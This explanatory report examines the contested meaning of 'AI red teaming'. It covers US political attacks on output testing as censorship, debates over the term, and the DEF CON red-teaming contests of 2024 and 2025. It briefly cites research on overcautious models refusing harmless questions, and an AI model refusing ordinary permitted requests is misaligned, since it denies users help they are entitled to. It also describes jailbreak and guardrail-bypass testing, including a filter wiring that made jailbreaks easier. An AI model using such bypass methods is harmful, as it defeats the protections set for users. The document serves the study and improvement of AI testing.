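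Republican inquiries into AI and speech had begun by then. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz questioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, about its part in drafting Biden's order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his questions, including one about every federal grant and contract RAND had received for work on misinformation or AI. In December he wrote a letter complaining about European influence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes the letter and also accuses the Biden administration of "censorship-enabling restrictions" on technology companies. The House Judiciary Committee published a report on AI and free speech that month. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration.

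The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, attacked red teaming itself in its September 2025 report, *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*. The committee spent most of the report accusing CISA, which runs its own security red teams, of pressuring social media companies. Four of the 34 pages of argument concern AI. The committee wrote there that the Biden administration "vastly expanded the definition of red-teaming to capture social harms". It saw NIST's guidance and ARIA, a NIST testing programme, as the beginnings of "a censorship apparatus for AI".

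The order's definition did go beyond security, as the committee said, and the committee quoted the Center for Cybersecurity Policy on this point. NIST also advised developers to manage hateful content and disinformation. It is reasonable to be uneasy when a government agency gives private companies such advice, since a developer that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to ignore it, even if it is "voluntary."

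Other parts of the committee's argument are weaker. The administration adopted the broad meaning but did not create it. OpenAI had used "red teaming" for both hate speech and weapons tests seven months before the order. The committee also described the older practice as a search for technical flaws that hackers could exploit, which leaves out the soldiers and intelligence officers who used the term first. It listed misinformation among the harms in the order's definition, but the word does not appear there. The order dealt with misleading outputs separately, in its advice to federal agencies.

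The committee also claimed that companies had to undergo ARIA testing because they had signed the White House commitments. The July 2023 text commits the companies to internal and external red-teaming, but it doesn't require ARIA testing or give NIST or any other agency the right to test their models. ARIA's pilot also had little to do with political opinions, since its three scenarios concerned television spoilers, meal planning and travel advice. In its pages on AI, the committee gives no example of a reply that a developer changed because of ARIA. It mostly predicts what would have happened, concluding that it "may have been only a matter of time" before the administration censored AI.

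Few critics seem to mention red teaming by name. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, repeated Cruz's charge against ARIA, along with CISA officials' denials that they had ever coerced companies into regulating speech. The committee's discussion of AI doesn't mention the DEF CON contest, even though the White House had backed it, and no prominent critic appears to have objected to the contest.

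### "Woke AI" and two new names

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, directly targeted biased replies. It required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its examples of bias included a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, and another that refused to depict the achievements of white people but depicted those of other groups. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violates the principles, the vendor may have to pay for its removal.

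An agency has to look at what a chatbot says to tell whether it is neutral, so the order lets vendors document their compliance partly through evaluations. Someone therefore has to ask the model about different groups and compare the answers. This is very close to the DEF CON "overcorrection" challenge, in which participants looked for unequal treatment of a majority and a minority. The Trump administration evidently also considers biased output a defect worth testing for. It disagrees with its predecessor about which bias is the problem, and its order applies to government purchases rather than to all developers.

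Britain dealt with the overlap by separating security from bias and freedom of speech. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change.

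If the work was to stay the same, the new name was mainly meant to prevent a misunderstanding about it. Another plausible motive is that the British government wanted to stay close to Washington, though it did not give this as a reason. Three days before the change, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had warned against ideological bias and censorship in AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

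In June 2025 the American equivalent, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had been carried out under the guise of national security. But he kept the centre's work on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

### Did the shared word help the critics?

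The best evidence that the broad meaning affected politics is in the Senate committee's footnotes. To show that red-teaming meant policing speech, the committee cited the definition in NIST's draft guide to dual-use models. The guide was about severe misuse, and it would have been weak support for the committee's claim without the definition's phrase about discriminatory outputs. The accusation, which began over hateful and misleading replies, also reached CAISI, the main federal body for testing dangerous capabilities. The committee recommended that Congress prevent CAISI from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms" before considering any new AI regulation.

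Still, the critics had other reasons for suspicion, most of them older. The fight over social media gave them their argument and many of their terms. In 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject a lawsuit over the alleged pressure on platforms, because the states that sued had not shown a "concrete link" between the pressure and the platforms' restrictions, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. The dispute continued after the ruling, and Senate Republicans held another hearing on the subject in October 2025, a week after the committee's report came out.

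People also had reasons to complain about chatbots that had nothing to do with the definition of "red teaming." In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Even people who didn't know what a red team was could conclude from those pictures that developers were building politics into their products.

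Some critics objected to regulation itself, or to the word "safety". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* attacked a Texas bill that would have required approval before anyone used an AI system, and put "safety" in quotation marks when linking the bill's standards to censorship. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported that Cruz's plan to protect free speech included an overhaul of NIST's AI goals. When Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill on AI censorship in 2026, her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* cited the House report of December 2024 and a White House policy framework in support.

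The shared word "red-teaming" probably made it easier to extend the censorship charge to catastrophic-risk testing, but it is unlikely to have caused the charge. If Biden's order had used "red-teaming" only for tests of weapons and hacking, and "output testing" for discrimination, Cruz could still have objected to NIST's advice on hateful content, and the rest of the committee's argument would have changed little. But he would have found it harder to connect that advice with the dual-use guide.

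Defenders of the broad approach can also reply that testing for discrimination was never a distraction from safety. Biden's order gave hiring, housing and healthcare as examples of areas where AI could deepen existing discrimination. A system that rejects qualified tenants because of their race does real harm and often breaks laws that long predate chatbots, and testers can find this fault without policing opinions. The reply is strong for systems that make decisions about people but weaker for a chatbot's remarks on a disputed political question, where a tester has to decide which answers count as biased. The order's phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs" covered both cases.

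Catastrophic-risk testing recovered some of its political support once hacking became the main worry. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the announcement alarmed officials and helped bring about a reversal at the White House. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models, with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reported that the order provided for testing within 30 days of a model's public release, whereas an earlier draft had specified 90. A letter posted that month by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, praised CAISI's staff as trusted partners of the leading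 AI companies, nine months after Cruz's committee warned that the centre might curtail speech.

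## Should probing a chatbot for bad replies be called red teaming?

Critics of using "red teaming" this broadly worry about what the name leads people to believe and which other tests it displaces. Few of them object to testing chatbots for bad replies. Some want to reserve the term for imitating an attacker, while others want to keep it and broaden the practice. Defenders think the term's meaning has changed before and can change again. Meanwhile, the organisers of the DEF CON contest have redesigned it twice.

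### The case for the security meaning

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published a week before OpenAI launched GPT-4, objects to calling this practice red teaming because it tests safety rather than security. Security work protects a system from outside threats, and a cybersecurity red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Prompting a chatbot for harmful replies explores what harm the model might do to the world, which is a safety question. Khlaaf thought the right name was probably "boundary or stress testing", which means giving a system extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways it can fail.

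The name matters partly because each field has its own methods. Khlaaf recommended a safety engineering method that starts by defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its "operational design domain". A self-driving car, for example, may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets. The assessors then list the hazards within that domain and rank them by probability and severity. An invented court case is a serious hazard in a law firm but hardly one in a tool for writing fiction. Aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task either.

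Khlaaf acknowledged that these methods can't be applied directly to large models. Engineers can estimate how often a conventional safety device will fail when needed, but they can't yet do this for a large model, and it is hard to say how much risk is tolerable. Calling the work stress testing would make its purpose clearer, but wouldn't settle how to do it well.

After the 2023 contest, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also compared prompt hacking to stress testing, in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* It listed what a focus on prompts leaves out, including theft of the model, poisoned training data and AI systems that don't use language. But CSET proposed a broader definition covering security as well as safety. It warned that a legal requirement for "red-teaming" without an agreed definition would be wide open to interpretation.

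A year later, CSET (2024) found that people at DEF CON mostly used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial testing with prompts, although most attendees from cybersecurity still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks. CSET concluded that the two kinds of testing need different expertise and can't replace each other. These findings make a return to the security meaning less likely, but they make it more important for people to say which kind of test they mean.

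Sven Cattell, who helped organise the 2023 contest, objected to its name in the abstract for a keynote at the security conference BSides Las Vegas in August 2024. He wrote that some of the new red-teamers were doing "brand safety work" by making it harder for models to say bad things, while others were doing safety assessments, such as tests for bias. He thought neither was really red teaming because there was no adversary, and he included himself among those abusing the term, as organiser of the "misnamed Generative Red Team". The second Generative Red Team opened three days later.

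"Brand safety" is a fair description when someone spends an hour coaxing out a slur that nobody else will see, since the main risk is to the company's reputation. It fits less well when the test is how a chatbot answers a person in distress, who could be hurt by a bad reply. Cattell's requirement of an adversary would also exclude some older red teaming, such as the work of the CIA's Red Cell, which argued against the agency's prevailing view. The Red Cell is only a partial precedent for chatbot testing, though, because a crowdworker collecting insults from a chatbot isn't challenging anybody's view.

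### What the *Hackers' Almanack* objects to

In February 2025 DEF CON, with the University of Chicago, published its first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers on the 2024 conference. Much of the best-known section, "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", is an essay by Cattell, who objects to the term "red teaming" among other things.

His first complaint was about missing documentation. A tester can't show that a model has gone wrong without knowing what it is supposed to do, and he thought that most model cards, which are meant to explain this, fail to do so. He also complained that organisations build their evaluations separately, although no small team at a company, university or agency can anticipate every use of a model. Finally, he wanted models to have an equivalent of CVE, the system for cataloguing software flaws, so that developers could build on one another's discoveries.

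Cattell called the term "muddled and messy". When policymakers ask companies to red-team their models, the companies in practice run a set of evaluations and report the results. He argued that evaluations can't replace red teaming, because they test for known problems and red teaming looks for unknown ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft make the same distinction, although they use "red teaming" broadly.

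The *Almanack* recommends deciding first what an AI system should and should not do, then designing and testing it accordingly, with red-team attacks as one kind of test. Cattell took medical devices as a model. He said regulators ask manufacturers for fairly vague "best efforts" before release but set detailed requirements for handling reports of flaws. Red teaming could be one of these efforts, with the details left to the company. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* presented the *Almanack* mainly as a call to track flaws systematically.

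The section's broadest claim is that "a collection of great hacks" has not made AI systems secure. That is true if "secure" means that nobody can break them, but Cattell himself set a lower standard, that any break should be "expensive and short lived". Collected attacks can help meet that standard. Facebook's researchers, for example, used hostile conversations to train a classifier that protected their chatbot. The complaint about documentation is harder to answer, because graders in most of the 2023 contest had only the organisers' wording to go by when deciding what counted as a failure.

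### The case for recovering older methods

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) would keep the term but broaden the practice. They define red teaming as a critical thinking exercise and complain that cybersecurity had already narrowed it to a contest between attackers and defenders. In their view, a red team should ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could make a system fail in the real world.

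"Red Teaming AI Red Teaming" proposes working at two levels. Micro-level red teaming tests the model, while macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who might be affected and what the system must never do. At design, it considers how people might game the system or rely on it too much, and whether the planned oversight would work. Prompting a finished chatbot can't answer most of these questions, because a chatbot can give polite, accurate replies and still be the wrong tool for deciding who gets a loan.

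Some of the 26 people Singh and colleagues interviewed had a similar view. A cybersecurity practitioner identified in the study as Will said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," but to tell organisations that they needed a risk assessment. He thought much of the new red teaming was ordinary checking that companies should have done before release, whereas a red team should look for what nobody has considered. Another, Ryan, wanted red teams to ask who made a model, what it would be connected to and whether someone could replace it on a public download site.

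Singh and colleagues agree that chatbot testers should learn from the older methods. They also object that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. But most of their interviewees thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other assessments. By then it is usually too late to ask whether the product should exist. Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, said her team red-teamed only major releases because doing more would be expensive and slow down experiments. A company that takes this view is unlikely to pay for seven stages.

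Both studies have ties to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helped host the 2023 contest, so they are not independent support for the same view. The alliance co-produced the interview study, and two of the 2025 proposal's three authors belong to it. The interview study cites interviews from the second half of 2023, so it describes the field when ChatGPT was still new.

The enlarged meaning could also make the word even less informative. Questioning a product's purpose, data and eventual retirement is a large part of good management, and some of that work already has other names, such as impact assessment and design review. A company that said it had red-teamed a model in this sense would still have to explain what it had done. The enlarged practice also needs people who can disagree with their employer and still be heard. Singh and colleagues quote Micah Zenko's book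 on red teams, which describes this problem as a balance between "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance".

### The case for a broad usage

Cybersecurity borrowed "red team" from the military, and AI testers then borrowed it from cybersecurity, as CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* recounts. Security professionals adapted the military term to computers, so they have little standing to forbid further changes. However, their version kept an opponent who was trying to win, and much chatbot testing has no such opponent. Confusion about the term also matters more once governments use it in orders and guidelines.

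A better argument for the broad usage is that AI systems can cause harm when nobody is attacking them. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered, though nobody had attacked the chatbot. Singh and colleagues describe Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. A request for "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of Black people, and some prompts that mentioned a beach and the ocean produced nudity. A test that considers only malicious attackers could easily miss such failures.

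The usual reply is that these cases show that testing is needed but not that it should be called red teaming. Sam, an interviewee who works on responsible AI, disliked using the term for content tests because "it does cast our users as the adversary". The name can also encourage the wrong method. People trying to break a chatbot don't use it as customers do, so their results can't show how often customers encounter problems. David, an expert on auditing algorithms, proposed imagining before release what could go wrong, then studying what happens to real users. He suggested that drawing only white female nurses is less of a fault in a model that nobody ever asks for a nurse.

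Defenders also argue that a broad practice lets in people who notice problems that experts miss. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the 2023 challenges, told Oremus that she had seen something unexpected in every exercise she had joined. Singh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of useful knowledge: how AI systems work, how a particular profession works, and what people in a particular culture find harmful. Roxana, a physician who also works on machine learning, told them that success on medical exam questions doesn't show that a model is good at practising medicine. Another interviewee, Paras, said that the buyer of an expensive medical system was unlikely to use it to produce swear words. He was more worried about wrong advice, which takes a medical expert to recognise.

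Others thought this openness had gone too far. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing" and asked why anyone should trust findings from people picked off the street. Chowdhury's experience doesn't show what a professional team would have found in the same models. The medical examples support inviting doctors, but not necessarily everyone. The case for wide participation is stronger for cultural harms. The 2023 participant who noticed that a chatbot had left out an Oklahoma politician's part in racist laws knew something that few professional testers would.

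### One label for many methods

Feffer and Sinha take a middle position. They accept a broad use of the term "red teaming" but warn of "security theater". They base this on a comparison of six red-teaming exercises and another of 104 research papers.

The six exercises were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, Anthropic's two on versions of Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON contest. Feffer and Sinha compared what each one tested, which risks it covered, who took part, what resources they had and what came of the findings. Members of the public and crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while accounts of two exercises mention six or seven months of testing before release. People with little time tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated risks may have gone entirely untested.

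All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led developers to withhold the model. That could mean developers were able to fix what the testers found, or that the findings were never going to affect the release. Outsiders often couldn't tell which, because developers of publicly available models gave few details of their fixes.

Feffer and Sinha divided the risks in the papers into "dissentive" risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute, and "consentive" risks, on which people agree. Hate speech is an example of a dissentive risk, and leaking private information is an example of a consentive one.

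| Method | Disputed risks | Agreed risks | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write or check the attacks by hand | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| People use AI to help, for example to write prompts | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program alters a prompt until it works | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| The attack targets a specific weakness, such as poor handling of rare languages | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
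| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with disputed risks. Feffer and Sinha concluded that researchers had spent "undue effort" on replies that might be acceptable in some contexts. They also cited research showing that overcautious models would refuse harmless questions, such as how to buy a can of Coke.

The count doesn't fully support this conclusion. Feffer and Sinha treated questions about building a bomb as a disputed risk, partly because related information is available on Wikipedia, so a disputed risk isn't necessarily minor. They also searched for papers on "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" because the techniques are similar. The table is therefore better evidence of the many ways researchers attack models than of how many activities they call red teaming.

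Their remedy is a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Organisers should state in advance which model they are testing, against what threat, and how much risk is acceptable. They should consider whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, and afterwards they should say who will see the report and who is responsible for repairs. The think tank IAPS (2024) similarly asked NIST to define and distinguish the types of AI red-teaming. For catastrophic misuse, it wanted "adversary simulation", a realistic imitation of well-resourced, persistent attackers, which is close to the original security exercise.

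Keeping the word but requiring people to specify the type of test is probably the most workable of these proposals, because it doesn't depend on millions of people changing their vocabulary. Its weakness is that the description is too long for a headline, unlike "red-teamed" itself. A precise label also wouldn't make red-teaming sufficient on its own. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, argue that developers should combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, because red-teaming can identify risks but can't judge a system's overall safety.

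### The 2024 and 2025 contests

At DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers tried to fix several of these problems. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate program for filtering harmful requests and replies. They received a model card that described what the system was for and made deliberately unachievable claims about it. They now had to show a "flaw", meaning behaviour that departed from the documented purpose, rather than a reply that was bad in general. A panel from the developer and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card.

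One bad reply was usually not enough. AI Village explained that a developer could dismiss a single example as a fluke, so participants needed a representative set of prompts that showed a tendency to fail. Suppose a developer claims in a model card that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request that gets through is no evidence against the claim, which implies that 5% will. If 12 out of 100 representative requests get through, that is strong evidence against the claim, since a filter that stopped 95% would let through 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time.

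The contest software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not mislead the judges by selecting only the failures, as was possible in the 2023 maths challenge.

Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues, who included members of the judging panel, put the total paid in bounties at $7,400, while the *Almanack* gives $7,850. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one instance of a known problem. To keep people engaged, it introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic flaws. It stopped paying $50 for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day because so many had arrived.

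One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but the $50 payments in between kept him going. He learned to collect better evidence and eventually earned $2,350. His case is some evidence that hackers can learn to do proper evaluations, although the panel gave him a lot of individual help.

Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the card's broad description of OLMo's purpose could include legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out this use. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not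 guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. A security red team might report this sort of fault, because it lay in the connection between two components.

The 2024 format gave testers a written standard and a developer who had to respond, both of which Cattell had found missing. It had no named adversary, and most participants still tried to bypass the guardrails and get harmful replies. The judges still had to decide what was harmful, which sometimes depended on why a user wanted the information or on a particular country's laws and customs.

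Judging a model against its own documentation also lets the developer resolve a flaw by changing the document instead of the model. McGregor and colleagues expected the new warning about legal advice to reduce harm among responsible users. But a lawyer who never reads the model card could still receive invented cases, and few failures would count as flaws if a developer promised almost nothing. McGregor and colleagues suggested that developers could instead list the uses they support and treat all others as not permitted. This is close to the operational design domain that Khlaaf had recommended the year before, though it is hard to ask of companies that sell their models as suitable for nearly everything.

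The workload was another problem. McGregor and colleagues compared judging each report to a small peer review, and some reports contained claims that their own data contradicted. AI Village had expected such disputes and warned beforehand that both sides could lie with statistics. It had also pointed out that the maintainers of the public database of software vulnerabilities were already struggling with a backlog.

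In 2025 the contestants tested evaluations instead of a model. This followed from Cattell's argument in the *Almanack* that evaluations can be flawed and that testers should be able to report the flaws. The 2024 contest had shown why this mattered, because OLMo's developers had used benchmark results in its model card as evidence that the model did what they intended. If a benchmark is faulty, a developer can publish a false claim in good faith. But even a sound evaluation covers only the problems its makers thought to include, so someone still has to look for others.
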